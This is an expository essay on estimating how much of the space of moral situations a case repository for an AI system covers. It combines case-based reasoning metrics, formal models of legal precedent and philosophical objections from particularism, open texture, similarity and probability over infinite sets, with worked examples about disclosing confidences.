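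Smyth and Keane wanted to know which cases a system could safely delete, since a large collection is slow to search. They tested a program that valued houses using 50 cases, of which 20 were pivotal, 5 were auxiliary and 25 were support cases in seven groups. The 50 cases solved all 160 test problems, but 27 would have been enough: the pivotal cases and one from each support group. Smyth and Keane then let the program learn new cases but store no more than 75. Competence fell to 86% when it deleted cases at random and to 80% when it deleted the cases that saved it the least work. A rule that spared pivotal cases kept competence at 100%. Editors who prune a moral repository by how often users need each case could similarly delete the only case about a rare emergency.

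*An Efficient and Effective Procedure for Updating a Competence Model* (Smyth and McKenna, 2000) turns these sets into a score for the whole collection. It puts cases whose coverage or reachability sets overlap into the same competence group, so no case in one group helps with problems in another. The heart medication, insulin and desert cases form one group, and the surprise party case forms a second. If n cases can decide a given case, each of them gets 1/n of a point for it. The heart medication case scores 1 + ½ + ½ = 2, and the surprise party case scores 1. The scores of the cases that a trimmed repository would need add up to 3. Because this total is a number of cases rather than a percentage, an editor can use it to rank two versions of a repository but not to work out how much is missing.

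An earlier formula of Smyth's and McKenna's uses similarity instead:

group coverage = 1 + (number of cases in the group) × (1 − density)

Density is the average similarity between cases in a group. A group of ten cases with a density of 0.8 scores 3, while a more varied group of ten with a density of 0.5 scores 6. The repository's total is the sum of its group scores.

### Using the stored cases to stand for future problems

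Nobody can list every future problem, so both papers use the stored cases as a sample of them. Smyth and Keane acknowledge that their model becomes unreliable if the sample is poor. Smyth and McKenna elsewhere defend the assumption that the stored cases represent future problems, arguing that case-based reasoning would otherwise be the wrong method for the task.

That reply is fair for a system that has served users for years. For a young repository, it assumes that the stored cases resemble future situations, which is what the editors want to find out. Taken literally, the assumption also guarantees perfect coverage, because every stored case can decide itself.

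Leave-one-out testing removes this guarantee. The editors take out one case at a time and check whether the remaining cases can decide it. Suppose a case about confidences can decide another only when both belong to the same cell. Then the six cases that are alone in their cells fail and the other 34 pass, which gives 85%. This equals the Good–Turing estimate of coverage because both subtract the share of cases that are alone in their cells, so it also depends on the cases being a random sample.

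Leave-one-out testing also penalises a collection for having no duplicates. In the house-valuation program, no other case could solve any of the 20 pivotal cases, so the score could not exceed 60%, although the program solved all 160 test problems. An editor could raise the score by adding a near-copy of each pivotal case, but the collection still couldn't decide anything new.

### Predicting how many cases a system needs

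Leake and Wilson (2011), in *How Many Cases Do You Need?*, looked for a method that would work while a collection was still small. Theirs generates problems at random instead of reusing stored ones:

1. Generate n problems from the whole problem space.
2. Find the stored case closest to each problem.
3. If that case is not similar enough to cover the problem, add the cost of leaving it uncovered.
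4. Divide the total cost by n.

If every uncovered problem counts as 1, the result is the share of the space that is uncovered. Statisticians call this a Monte Carlo method because it estimates a quantity by random sampling. It needs a rule for when a case is close enough, which could be based on embedding distance for texts, but it doesn't need the correct answers to the generated problems. For the confidences repository, drawing cells with equal probability would give about the same 67% as counting filled cells.

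To predict future growth, Leake and Wilson fitted a curve to the estimates as the number of cases, x, increased:

f(x) = c · (1 − (x + b)^−p)

Here c is the ceiling that competence approaches, p controls how quickly, and b shifts the curve sideways. If c = 0.9, b = 1 and p = 0.5, competence is 72% at 24 cases, 81% at 99 and 85.5% at 399, so the first 24 cases add far more than the last 300. The method makes predictions only once the curve has begun to flatten, because earlier points contain too little information about the ceiling.

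Leake and Wilson tested the Monte Carlo method on four public datasets. The tasks were to recognise advertisements among web images (Ads), classify particles (MiniBOONE), predict people's income level (Adult) and judge whether a car would be acceptable to buyers (Car). For each dataset, they built a growing collection of cases from one tenth of the data and measured its accuracy on the rest. The program answered each problem from the three nearest cases. The Monte Carlo method sampled 50 points. They compared it with leave-one-out testing on every stored case and on a sample of the same size.

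The aim was to predict how many cases the program would need to come within 5% of its final accuracy. After 120 cases, the prediction errors were as follows, as percentages of the experiment's final number of cases.

| Dataset | Leave-one-out, limited sample | Leave-one-out, all cases | Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ads | no prediction | 19% | 15% |
| MiniBOONE | no prediction | 27% | 2% |
| Adult | 5% | 13% | 10% |
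| Car | 1,038% | 15% | 18% |

"No prediction" means that the program could not fit the curve. At this point the Monte Carlo method was never off by more than 18%. Averaged over the experiment, it made larger errors than leave-one-out testing in predicting the number of cases, but it could often make a prediction when the other methods could not. It generally predicted the benefit of the next few cases well. Full leave-one-out testing was the best method for estimating current accuracy on the Adult and Car data.

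The formula makes large errors likely because its forecasts are sensitive to p. To come within 5% of the ceiling when b = 1, the program needs 399 cases if p is 0.5, about 146 if p is 0.6, and about 1,788 if p is 0.4. With a ceiling of 90%, the curves for p = 0.6 and p = 0.4 predict competence of 80% and 70% at 40 cases. One estimate from 50 random points has a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish the two curves reliably. The makers of a moral repository would be wise to treat such a forecast as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

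Leake and Wilson also calculated the group coverage score at each size. Accuracy rose quickly and levelled off, but the score kept rising almost in a straight line. This is probably because the average similarity within a group hardly changes when new cases resemble the old ones, so the score grows in proportion to the number of cases. At a density of 0.8, a group scores 3 with ten cases and 21 with a hundred, even if the last 90 don't help the system solve any new problems. Smyth and Keane's sets remain useful for choosing which cases to delete from a good collection, but an editor can't use the group coverage score to decide when to stop adding cases.

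Later work also considers which cases to request. *Case-Base Maintenance Beyond Case Deletion* (Schack, 2023) distinguishes two assumptions. The first is that the current cases are a good sample of possible problems. The second is that, in the long run, past problems will resemble future ones closely enough for the system to find a suitable case. A collection spread evenly over the space of possible problems can violate the second assumption if users' problems cluster in one part of it. Future problems can also differ from past ones because users' habits change or because an adversary deliberately introduces unfamiliar ones, as spammers do to get past a filter.

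Schack's method for dealing with drift sorts stored cases into clusters, picks a cluster, changes one feature of the case at its centre and requests a solution to the result. This resembles the one-feature variations in the University of Washington process, except that the clusters determine which case to vary. Schack tested the idea on simulated journeys through a network of 100 places, where a program can solve any journey it generates. For a moral repository, someone would first have to check that the altered situation made sense, and experts would then have to provide the solution.

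### When the correct answer is in dispute

All four of Leake and Wilson's datasets have labels that count as correct. A moral repository has no such labels, so its makers have to replace the word "correctly" in the definition of competence.

The makers could score the system against a panel's majority verdict. Suppose the panel is unanimous on 70 of 100 situations and splits 60–40 on the other 30. A system that always gave the majority verdict would score 100%, but it would agree with a randomly chosen panellist only 88% of the time (0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 60%). If the makers measured agreement with individuals instead, the curve might level off at 88%. They could mistake this for a limit on what cases can achieve, or go on buying cases to close a gap caused by disagreement within the panel. It seems better to count contested situations separately, or to accept any verdict that most of the panel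 finds tolerable. The Washington process would suit the second option, since its raters score how appropriate each type of reply is.

A program that values houses can adapt a stored case by adding a sum for an extra bedroom, but nobody has a comparable rule for turning a verdict about a brother into a verdict about an employer. The competence of a moral repository therefore depends partly on the person or model doing the adapting, and a better model could raise the score without any change to the cases. Leake and Wilson similarly note that designers of ordinary systems can either collect more cases or improve how the system adapts them.

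Leake and Wilson's procedure could also weight gaps by their stakes, because it can assign a different penalty to each uncovered problem. They used equal penalties and left unequal ones for later research.

Panel verdicts on new situations are a form of held-out testing. Researchers in AI and law instead ask whether earlier decisions leave a later judge any choice, a test that does not require anyone to know the right answer.

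### When a precedent forces an outcome

The philosopher John Horty proposed two formal models of how precedents constrain later decisions. The simpler one, the result model, formalises a fortiori reasoning ("all the more so"). If a side won on one set of facts, it must also win on any facts at least as strong for it. The model represents facts as factors, each of which always favours the same side.

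van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, add a definition that amounts to full coverage. They call a collection complete when it forces an outcome in every possible situation. A natural measure of partial coverage is then the share of situations in which the stored cases force an outcome.

A small example about confidences, separate from the grid, uses two factors for disclosure and two against:

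- **p1:** someone could come to serious harm if the assistant stays silent.
- **p2:** the person asking is a close relative of the confider.
- **c1:** the assistant promised secrecy.
- **c2:** the person asking could use the information against the confider.

Each factor can be present or absent, so there are 2⁴ = 16 situations. The repository has two cases. In the first, a man has stopped taking his insulin, the assistant has promised secrecy, and his flatmate asks why he looks ill. The experts decide that the assistant should disclose, so p1 outweighs c1. In the second, a woman has told the assistant about a new savings account, and the husband who is divorcing her asks about it. The experts decide that the assistant should withhold the information, so c2 outweighs p2.

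| Factors present | Neither c1 nor c2 | c1 only | c2 only | c1 and c2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither p1 nor p2 | open | open | withhold | withhold |
| p1 only | disclose | disclose (decided) | open | open |
| p2 only | open | open | withhold (decided) | withhold |
| p1 and p2 | disclose | disclose | open | open |

The flatmate case forces disclosure wherever p1 is present and c2 is absent. Adding p2 or removing c1 only strengthens the argument for disclosure, so the case decides four situations, including its own. The divorce case likewise forces withholding in the four situations where c2 is present and p1 is absent. Coverage is therefore 8 of 16, or 50%, while counting filled cells would give 2 of 16.

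The stored cases now decide one of two situations from the first section but not the other. When the brother asks about the heart medication after a promise, the factors are p1, p2 and c1, so the flatmate case forces the assistant to tell him. When an employer asks about a man's insulin after a promise, the factors are p1, c1 and c2. Neither the flatmate case nor the divorce case forces an outcome there, because the employer could use the information against the man, and neither case shows how to weigh that against a serious danger.

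### What the next verdict would add

A case forces an outcome in 2^(a + b) situations, where a is the number of factors favouring the winning side that were absent from the case, and b is the number favouring the losing side that were present. A case therefore covers more situations when the winning side had fewer factors in its favour and more against it.

The value of a new case therefore depends on its verdict. Suppose the editors ask the experts about the employer and the insulin. If the experts favour disclosure, p1 alone outweighs both c1 and c2, which settles four open situations and raises coverage to 12 of 16. If they favour withholding, the verdict settles only that situation and raises coverage to 9 of 16. Asking about an easy situation, in which p1 is the only factor, would add nothing. With suitable verdicts, two more cases would be enough to decide all 16 situations.

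Real sets of factors are much larger. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) describes CATO, a program for reasoning about trade secret disputes, which has 13 factors for each side. If these could occur in any combination, there would be 2²⁶ (about 67 million) situations. A precedent with equally many factors on each side forces an outcome in 2¹³, or 8,192, of them, so it would take at least 8,192 such precedents to decide every situation. A precedent in which the winning side had one factor and the losing side had five would decide 16 times as many situations. Difficult cases like this one decide more situations each, but experts are also more likely to disagree about them.

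van Woerkom and colleagues automated the search for open situations. Their program uses a solver, software that looks for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, to find a situation in which no stored case forces an outcome. It obtains the verdict, adds the case and searches again. They tried it on invented data about a welfare benefit, using only the features that fitted the model. The search ended with a complete collection, in which only 19 cases were necessary to force every outcome. In that experiment a formula supplied the verdicts. A moral repository would need experts instead, but the solver would at least give them only situations that were still open.

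Some sets of features make completeness impossible. In an example from Van Woerkom and colleagues, a judge assesses the risk that someone will reoffend, and treats youth and past offences as signs of higher risk. A finite set of cases cannot decide the risk for a person who is older than anyone yet classed as high risk and has more past offences than anyone yet classed as low risk. Confidences could raise the same problem if the editors recorded how many people were in danger and how much the confider stood to lose, since both could exceed anything in the repository. Van Woerkom and colleagues solved the problem for reoffending by grouping together everyone over 100, after which one additional case was enough to make the set complete.

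### The same rule applied to the 40 cases

The grid of confidences has 12 filled cells out of 18. Forcing can decide some of the six empty ones, but only if the editors say which way each feature counts. Suppose the verdicts are that the assistant stays silent when a stranger asks and it made no promise, breaks a promise to an employer when the confider is in danger, and keeps a promise to say nothing to the family about harmless matters.

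| Assumption added | Cells newly decided | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 12 of 18 (67%) |
| A promise never favours disclosure | 3 (stranger, promise) | 15 of 18 (83%) |
| Danger to a third party favours disclosure at least as much as danger to the confider | 2 (employer, third party at risk) | 17 of 18 (94%) |
| A relative is at least as entitled to know as an employer | 1 (employer, promise, nobody at risk) | 18 of 18 (100%) |

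The last row decides the job-hunting case. If the assistant must keep a worker's plans from her family, it must also keep them from her employer. This conclusion is sensible, but it comes from the assumption about relatives as much as from any case. The editors could raise coverage from 67% to 100% without collecting another verdict, so they should publish the assumptions with the figure.

Such assumptions can fail when features interact. Van Woerkom and colleagues repeat an example where rain and heat are each reasons not to go jogging, but together may be a reason to go. Similarly, in the welfare data, living far from the hospital helps an applicant whose spouse is an out-patient but hurts one whose spouse is an in-patient. In a version of the data made up mostly of such features, about a third of the cases conflicted with others. In cases about confidences, being a relative usually favours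 disclosure, but may count against it when a sister is hiding from her family. A precedent about an ordinary brother would then force the wrong answer, and the coverage score would count that answer as a success.

### Recording the reason as well as the result

Horty's second model, the reason model, uses more information from each case. *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint* describes it as requiring later decisions to be consistent with how earlier ones weighed the reasons. In *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022), each case includes the factors that the judge considered sufficient to outweigh all the factors on the other side. The result model is then the special case in which the judge relies on every factor for the winning side.

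The heart medication case has factors p1, p2 and c1 and a verdict to disclose. By itself, under the result model, it forces an outcome in only two situations, because both p1 and p2 have to be present. If the experts add that the danger was reason enough, p2 no longer has to be present and the case covers four. The Washington group asked its legal experts to explain which aspects of a case led to their choice, so a repository built that way would already have some of these reasons. Asking for reasons takes much less work than finding new cases, but experts may give a broader reason than they would accept on reflection.

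A third approach, which *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) calls the strict model, treats a precedent as binding whenever its reason is present. In the example with 16 situations, every situation with p1 would then require disclosure and every situation with c2 would require withholding. At least one outcome would follow in 12 situations, but both would follow in four of them. The result model leaves these four open because danger and possible misuse occur together. The strict model thus raises coverage from 50% to 75% by assigning contradictory outcomes to these four situations.

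Even under the reason model, applying an old reason can extend it. *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation (with Appendix)* (2021) recounts a finding by Horty and Trevor Bench-Capon that simply following the rule from a precedent can change the law. Suppose the assistant cites the flatmate case and tells the employer about the insulin. If the editors store that decision, it sets a precedent that danger outweighs possible misuse as well as a promise, and a later panel can no longer treat the employer as an exception. Coverage has risen, though perhaps nobody has thought carefully about employers. A repository that stores an AI system's own decisions could fill many of its gaps this way, so the editors should separately report how much coverage comes from verdicts that people reviewed.

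### Conflicting precedents

One inconsistent verdict can affect many situations. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* gives a trade secret example in which the plaintiff wins one case but loses another that has more factors for the plaintiff and fewer for the defendant. A third case must then go to the plaintiff under one precedent and to the defendant under the other.

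Suppose a second panel considers the heart medication case and decides that the assistant should not tell the brother. Under the result model, the promise has now outweighed both factors for disclosure, so the assistant must withhold information whenever it has promised secrecy. The share of situations with a forced outcome rises from 8 of 16 to 12 of 16, or 75%. But in two of the 12, the flatmate case still forces disclosure, so the conflicts need a separate count, as on the grid. The repository now forces a single outcome in ten situations, contradictory outcomes in two and no outcome in four.

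van Woerkom and colleagues found how far this can go when they applied the result model to data on 5,873 people from COMPAS, a system that US courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. They treated each person's features as a case and whether the person reoffended as the verdict. Only 8.1% of the cases were consistent with the rest. Two unusual people accounted for much of the conflict. One was a 23-year-old man with 11 past offences who did not reoffend, and the other was a 49-year-old woman with none who did. His case forced an outcome in 4,036 cases and hers in 4,969.

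Reoffending is an event, not a decision based on earlier cases. When the researchers replaced the outcomes with labels from a simple risk rule that used only age and past offences, all 907 remaining cases were consistent, and six were enough to force every outcome in the data. Moral verdicts are probably more consistent than reoffending outcomes but less consistent than the rule's labels, since panels try to be consistent but have different members and make mistakes. Before calculating coverage, editors should find the cases that force the most outcomes and ask a second panel to confirm them.

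Courts can sometimes resolve a conflict by considering which court ruled and when. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) includes both factors in a formal model. A moral repository has no appeal court unless its makers establish one, and it isn't obvious that a later panel should override an earlier one. The makers could give priority to larger panels, or leave the contradiction in place and have the assistant treat those situations as open.

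### Factors nobody listed

As on the grid, a conflict may mean that the description of the cases leaves something out. *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation (with Appendix)* also notes this risk. Perhaps the woman with the heart condition had discussed the risks with her doctor and made an informed choice to stop the medication, while the man had given up on his insulin. If the editors add a fifth factor, c3, for an informed choice, the two verdicts no longer conflict, because the flatmate case then forces disclosure only when c3 is absent.

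There are now 32 situations, and the three cases force an outcome in 18 of them, or 56%, down from 75% before the change. The repository has become more accurate, because it no longer contradicts itself or extends a verdict about an informed choice to people who made no such choice.

A missing factor such as age may produce no conflict. If both original cases concern adults, the 50% figure also includes the outcomes they force for children. Once the editors add age as a factor, coverage depends on which side being a child favours. If it always favours disclosure, for instance because a parent should know, the flatmate case extends to children but the divorce case does not, and coverage is 12 of 32 situations, or 38%. If it favours neither side consistently, for instance because it favours telling a worried mother but counts against telling a stranger, neither case forces an outcome for children,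 and coverage falls to 8 of 32, or 25%.

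## The case that moral situations form no measurable space

Adding a confider's age lowered coverage most when being a child favoured disclosure in some cases and counted against it in others. Some philosophers think moral features generally behave like this. Others argue that concepts have no fixed limits, that two things are alike only in a chosen respect, or that nobody can take a percentage of "all possible situations".

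How far these arguments undermine a coverage figure depends on whether the figure is absolute or relative. An absolute figure would be the share of all possible moral situations that a repository covers, with nothing else to specify. A relative figure is the share it covers of a stated population of situations, under a stated rule for what counts as covered. The 67% of cells is relative to three features, and the 8.5% gap rate from the stratified audit is relative to three months of conversations. None of the researchers discussed so far calculates an absolute figure, but a phrase like "covers the space" suggests one.

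### Features that change sides

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends moral particularism, which in its most cautious form holds that moral judgment does not depend on a supply of principles. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he bases this view on the holism of reasons, the claim that a reason for an action in one case may be no reason in another, or a reason against it.

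Dancy's clearest example is about colour perception. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue. It is then no reason at all to believe the thing is red, rather than a reason that is outweighed. Dancy thinks moral reasons work the same way. Wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate, but that is no reason to do it. In the confidences repository, a promise of secrecy is normally a reason to stay silent. But if a man extracted the promise so that the assistant would help him hide his wife's passport from her, it is arguably no reason to stay silent.

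Holism is a serious problem for the measure based on forced outcomes. In the example with two stored cases and 16 situations, the cases forced an outcome in eight situations because each factor always favoured the same side. If any factor can favour either side, depending on the situation, each case forces an outcome only in its own situation, and coverage drops from 8 of 16 (50%) to 2 of 16 (13%). Dancy explicitly rejects forcing. He thinks experience of similar cases can inform a judgment by indicating what to look for, but cannot constrain it.

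A grid of full combinations works better, because each cell has its own verdict. The 16 situations allow 2¹⁶ (65,536) possible patterns of "disclose" and "withhold", and the grid can represent all of them, however often a factor switches between favouring disclosure and favouring withholding. The difficulty comes from features that are not on the grid. Dancy considers the principle that a promise is a reason to act. To complete it, somebody would have to add that the promise was not to do something immoral and was not made under duress, and he sees no obvious point at which such qualifications end. Adding each one to the grid as a yes-or-no factor would double the number of cells.

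The argument therefore depends on whether the list of qualifications is finite. *Particular Reasons* (Berker 2007) describes particularists as denying that anyone can state in finite terms when a feature gives rise to a reason. Richard Holton has defended a related view, on which some principle explains each moral truth but no finite set of principles explains them all. If either view is right, some cells in any finite grid will contain situations that call for opposite verdicts.

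Holism alone does not establish that moral situations form no measurable space. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) explains that reasons could depend on context in a regular way. The fact that a remark is funny might be a reason to make it only if the audience is receptive and the remark is not offensive. This reason depends on context, as holism says, but two conditions fully describe how. Some generalists (philosophers who think morality depends on principles) go further and argue that a wise person could judge new situations reliably only if finitely many considerations served as reasons, with finitely many conditions affecting them. Critics reply that people acquire knowledge in other areas without such principles, and that even a wise person's skill may fail in entirely new circumstances.

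Holism is also a claim about what is possible, so it is compatible with a consideration counting the same way in every situation that ever occurs. An editor needs to know how often considerations switch between counting for and against an act in the situations users bring, and an ingenious counterexample provides little evidence about that.

The most useful reply comes from the idea of a default reason, which Dancy himself has developed. If pain is bad by default, we don't need a further explanation of why it is bad in an ordinary case, but we do need one for any case where it isn't. An editor could likewise assume that a precedent's weighing of reasons holds in a new situation unless something in that situation changes it.

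Suppose the editors add one such condition, whether the confider is hiding from her family, and assume that it affects only a relative's claim to know. The 16 situations become 32. The stored cases still force an outcome in eight of the 16 situations where she is not hiding. Where she is hiding, they force an outcome in four of the eight situations where a non-relative asks, and the editors treat the eight where a relative asks as open. Coverage is 12 of 32, or 38%. If every factor could unpredictably switch which side it favors, coverage would be 2 of 32, or 6%.

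This reply works only for conditions that somebody has noticed. It also needs some features to be steadier than others, a view Garrett Cullity defends as weak particularism in Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory*. On his view, some considerations count for an action in one situation and against it in another, while others always count the same way. The editors might treat danger to life as steady and a family relationship as variable, and then concentrate their new cases on requests from relatives.

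### Concepts that meet unforeseen circumstances

Even a finite list of features consists of words, and the words may not clearly apply or fail to apply in every situation. The Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that most empirical concepts have an "open texture". Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, explain that a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the facts determine whether the word applies. Waismann imagined a cat that grew to a gigantic size or came back from the dead, and a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but emitted a new kind of radiation. People haven't decided whether to call these things "cat" and "gold" because they haven't needed to.

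Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but people can agree to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres. They cannot remove open texture this way because they don't know in advance where the doubt will arise. In *Open Texture*, Margalit states the argument that no set of rules can determine how a term applies in all possible situations, because we cannot imagine them all.

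Shapiro and Roberts also discuss the word "mother". People could once assume that the woman who produced the ovum also carried the child, until technology made it possible for another woman to carry it. Something similar could happen to "tell". Suppose a developer gives an assistant one memory for a whole family. A daughter tells it a secret and it promises not to tell anyone, but the memory makes a summary available when her father uses the assistant. Has the assistant told him? The 40 cases offer little help with this question because they assume that holding a secret and passing it on are separate events.

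H. L. A. Hart, a British legal philosopher, applied open texture to legal rules. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he discusses a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly applies to an ordinary car, but it is less clear whether it applies to a child's electric toy car. Caputo quotes the two handicaps that Hart thought anyone regulating the future must face, "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim". The lawmakers had not foreseen toy cars, and they had not decided how much quiet to give up for children's enjoyment. Similarly, the experts who decided the 40 cases have no settled view on shared memories, so somebody has to form one before a better measure could find it.

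The argument has limits. In a passage that Shapiro and Roberts quote, Waismann makes his claim only about "most of our empirical concepts," so extending it to moral concepts takes a further step. Ben-Yami (2025), in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, objects that Waismann does not properly separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. Auditors of a repository should separate them too. Better records would help reviewers who cannot tell whether the assistant made a promise because part of the log is missing, but not reviewers who have the full log and still do not know whether the assistant's words amount to a promise.

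Shapiro and Roberts reply that people make terms precise enough for the purpose at hand. When faced with an unexpected case, they can decide it, let the word have two senses, or coin a new term such as "gestational mother". Editors can do the same between audits, and in the meantime they can report the undecided situations separately. If reviewers of 200 situations find that 170 are covered, 26 are not and 4 fit no description on the grid, coverage is between 85% and 87%.

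That range describes situations that have already arisen. No sample taken before the developer built the shared memory would have included it, so its absence from the logs was no evidence that the repository could handle it.

### Likeness in no particular respect

Every measure so far depends on judging some situations to be alike. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), Nelson Goodman argued that such judgments are empty until somebody specifies the respect in which things are alike, and that specifying it makes the judgment nearly redundant.

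Goodman's most technical argument is against measuring how alike two things are by counting the properties they share. He treats a property as the class of things that have it. In a universe of three things, any two of them belong together in exactly two classes, the class of just those two and the class of all three. Every pair therefore shares two properties, so by this count no pair is more alike than any other.

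Satosi Watanabe, a physicist who worked on pattern recognition, proved a general version that he called the theorem of the ugly duckling. Each possible predicate is either true or false of each of N objects, so there are 2ᴺ predicates, including one that is true of nothing. (Goodman leaves that one out, so his total is one lower.) Any two objects share 2ᴺ⁻² predicates, because a predicate that is true of both can be true or false of each of the other N − 2. This number is the same for every pair, so by this measure an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

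Any two of the 40 cases about confidences share 2³⁸ predicates, about 275 billion out of 1.1 trillion. The heart medication case therefore has exactly as much in common with a case about a surprise party as with one about insulin.

Anyone who objects that nearly all of these predicates are absurd, such as "is either the heart medication case or the ninth case about a surprise party", still has to explain which ones are not. Quine (1969) made the same point when he argued that defining similarity by shared properties only leaves us to settle what counts as a property.

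Allowing only simple, yes-or-no predicates is not enough, because which predicates look simple depends on the starting vocabulary. The last column below shows whether the first two answers match.

| Situation | Did the assistant promise secrecy? | Does a relative ask? | Do the two answers match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A brother asks, after a promise | yes | yes | yes |
| A stranger asks, after a promise | yes | no | no |
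| A stranger asks, with no promise | no | no | yes |

Any two columns determine the third, so an editor can use any two without losing information. In the first two columns, the brother's situation shares one answer with that of the stranger after a promise and none with that of the stranger without a promise. In the last two columns, the counts are reversed, so the nearest precedent changes although the facts do not. Most people would regard the last column as artificial, but that is a judgment about what matters morally and does not follow from the logic.

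Goodman considers weighting properties by importance, which is also the way to avoid the conclusion of Watanabe's theorem, but he objects that importance changes with context and interest. At an airport, a spectator may compare bags by shape and colour, a pilot by weight and a passenger by destination. He also says that once somebody has named the respect in which two things are similar, calling them "similar" adds nothing. For example, saying that two cases are similar in involving danger to the confider means only that both involve it.

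Another of his arguments affects estimates that rely on sorting situations into kinds. He describes three discs, one red and blue, one blue and yellow, and one yellow and red. Each pair shares a colour, but no colour is common to all three. Suppose one confidence involves a promise and a danger, another a danger and an employer, and a third an employer and a promise. Reviewers comparing them in pairs might call each pair alike without finding a kind that includes all three. The Good–Turing estimate of missing mass needs a count of kinds, so pairwise judgments may not be enough to calculate it.

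Most of this argument is correct, and an editor can accept it. A repository's purpose gives a reason to weight some properties and ignore others. Psychologists have built such weights into formal models. Amos Tversky's contrast model (1977), in its simplest form, adds the weights of the features that two things share and subtracts the weights of those that only one of them has. Suppose the assistant made a promise in each of three cases, and an editor compares the heart medication case (danger, relative) with the insulin case (danger, employer) and a surprise party case (relative).

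| Weights | Heart medication and insulin | Heart medication and surprise party |
|---|---|---|
| Danger 3, all other features 1 | 4 − 2 = 2 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| Relative 3, employer 3, all other features 1 | 2 − 6 = −4 | 4 − 1 = 3 |

The first set of weights might suit someone deciding whether to raise an alarm, and the second someone deciding who is entitled to personal information. The model does not determine which set to use, but it makes the choice visible. That is an advantage over an embedding model, whose weights come from training on texts that may have had nothing to do with information shared in confidence.

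Goodman also accepts that similarity can sometimes be measured. When several laboratory methods for comparing colours or sounds produce closely matching maps, he accepts nearness on the map as a standard measure of similarity under those conditions. He thinks the results create this measure rather than reveal one that already existed. Editors could run a similar check by asking experts one fixed question in several ways, such as whether the verdict in one case is a good guide to whether the assistant should disclose in another. If the answers agree closely, the editors have a measure for that purpose, though it may be useless for another.

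### Percentages of an infinite set

Even if everyone agreed on which situations are alike, an absolute coverage percentage would still need a weight for each possible situation. Equal weights seem to be the only neutral choice, but they may not exist if there are infinitely many situations.

Waismann observes that one can always add detail to a description, which gives a reason to think there are infinitely many situations. If each situation has a written description of finite length, and there is no longest one, the descriptions form a countably infinite set, meaning they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. Their probabilities must add up to 1. But if all the probabilities were equal, they would add up to zero if each were zero and to infinity if each were greater than zero, so no uniform probability distribution exists.

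Taking the first n situations on the list and letting n grow does not solve the problem, because the answer depends on the order. Suppose a repository covers infinitely many situations and leaves infinitely many uncovered. Coverage approaches 50% if the list alternates between covered and uncovered situations, but 67% if the same situations are reordered so that two covered ones come before each uncovered one.

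Limiting the length of descriptions makes the set finite, but almost all the texts in it are gibberish, and most are as long as the limit allows. With 26 letters and a space, 96% of all possible texts of up to 1,000 characters are exactly 1,000 characters long.

Continuous quantities, such as time, do have uniform distributions, but they raise a different problem. In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked for the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The answer depends on how one picks the chord.

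- Picking two random points on the circumference and joining them gives 1/3, because the second point must fall on the third of the circle opposite the first.
- Picking a random distance from the centre along a radius, and drawing the chord at right angles there, gives 1/2, because the distance must be less than half the radius.
- Picking a random point inside the circle as the chord's midpoint gives 1/4, because the point must lie within a smaller circle that has half the radius and therefore a quarter of the area.

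Each method is uniform in its own terms. The same thing happens with confidences if the editors record how long ago the confider spoke. Suppose the possible times run from one day to ten years, and the repository covers only secrets confided less than a year ago. If every day has equal weight, it covers 10% of the range. If every tenfold increase has equal weight, so that going from one day to ten counts as much as going from 100 to 1,000, it covers 72%. Neither scale is obviously wrong. One more day probably matters more after the first day than after the 2,000th, which favours the second scale, but on moral rather than neutral grounds.

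The physicist Edwin Jaynes argued in 1973 that Bertrand's problem does have a single answer. Since the problem does not specify the circle's size or position, moving or resizing the circle should not change the answer, and only 1/2 meets this condition. Moral situations have no obvious counterpart to moving or resizing the circle. Nobody has proposed a transformation of a case about a shared confidence that plainly ought to leave every coverage figure unchanged.

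The better reply drops the assumption that all kinds of situation are equally likely. Suppose the first kind has probability 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8 and so on. These probabilities add up to 1 even though there are infinitely many kinds, and a repository with only the ten most common would cover 99.9% of the situations that arise. So an infinite number of possible kinds does not by itself rule out high coverage, and the missing mass is well defined even though the number of rare kinds is hard to estimate.

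An editor can also avoid infinity by counting actual situations. If an assistant had 12,000 conversations about confidences last quarter, a random draw can give each one a 1 in 12,000 chance. A smaller version of Bertrand's problem remains, because the editor could instead draw a user at random and then one of that user's conversations. If one person accounts for 3,000 of the conversations, the two methods could give different results. But the editor can state which method she used, and an auditor can repeat it.

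### Which figures the arguments defeat

The arguments from similarity and from infinite sets rule out an absolute figure for coverage, because cases are alike only in a chosen respect and situations have weight only under a chosen distribution. Open texture also counts against such a figure, because "all possible situations" has no definite boundary if the concepts that describe situations have none. Particularism rules it out only if the list of conditions that can reverse a reason is endless, which is still disputed.

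The objections mostly don't apply to a relative figure, because a publisher who names the population, the unit of sampling and the purpose has supplied what Goodman and Bertrand found missing. Goodman's argument still applies if the publisher doesn't say in what respect situations count as similar. For example, an editor might report the share of situations within a cosine distance of 0.3 without checking what that distance measures. Open texture widens the range of a figure for past situations and makes any forecast less certain.

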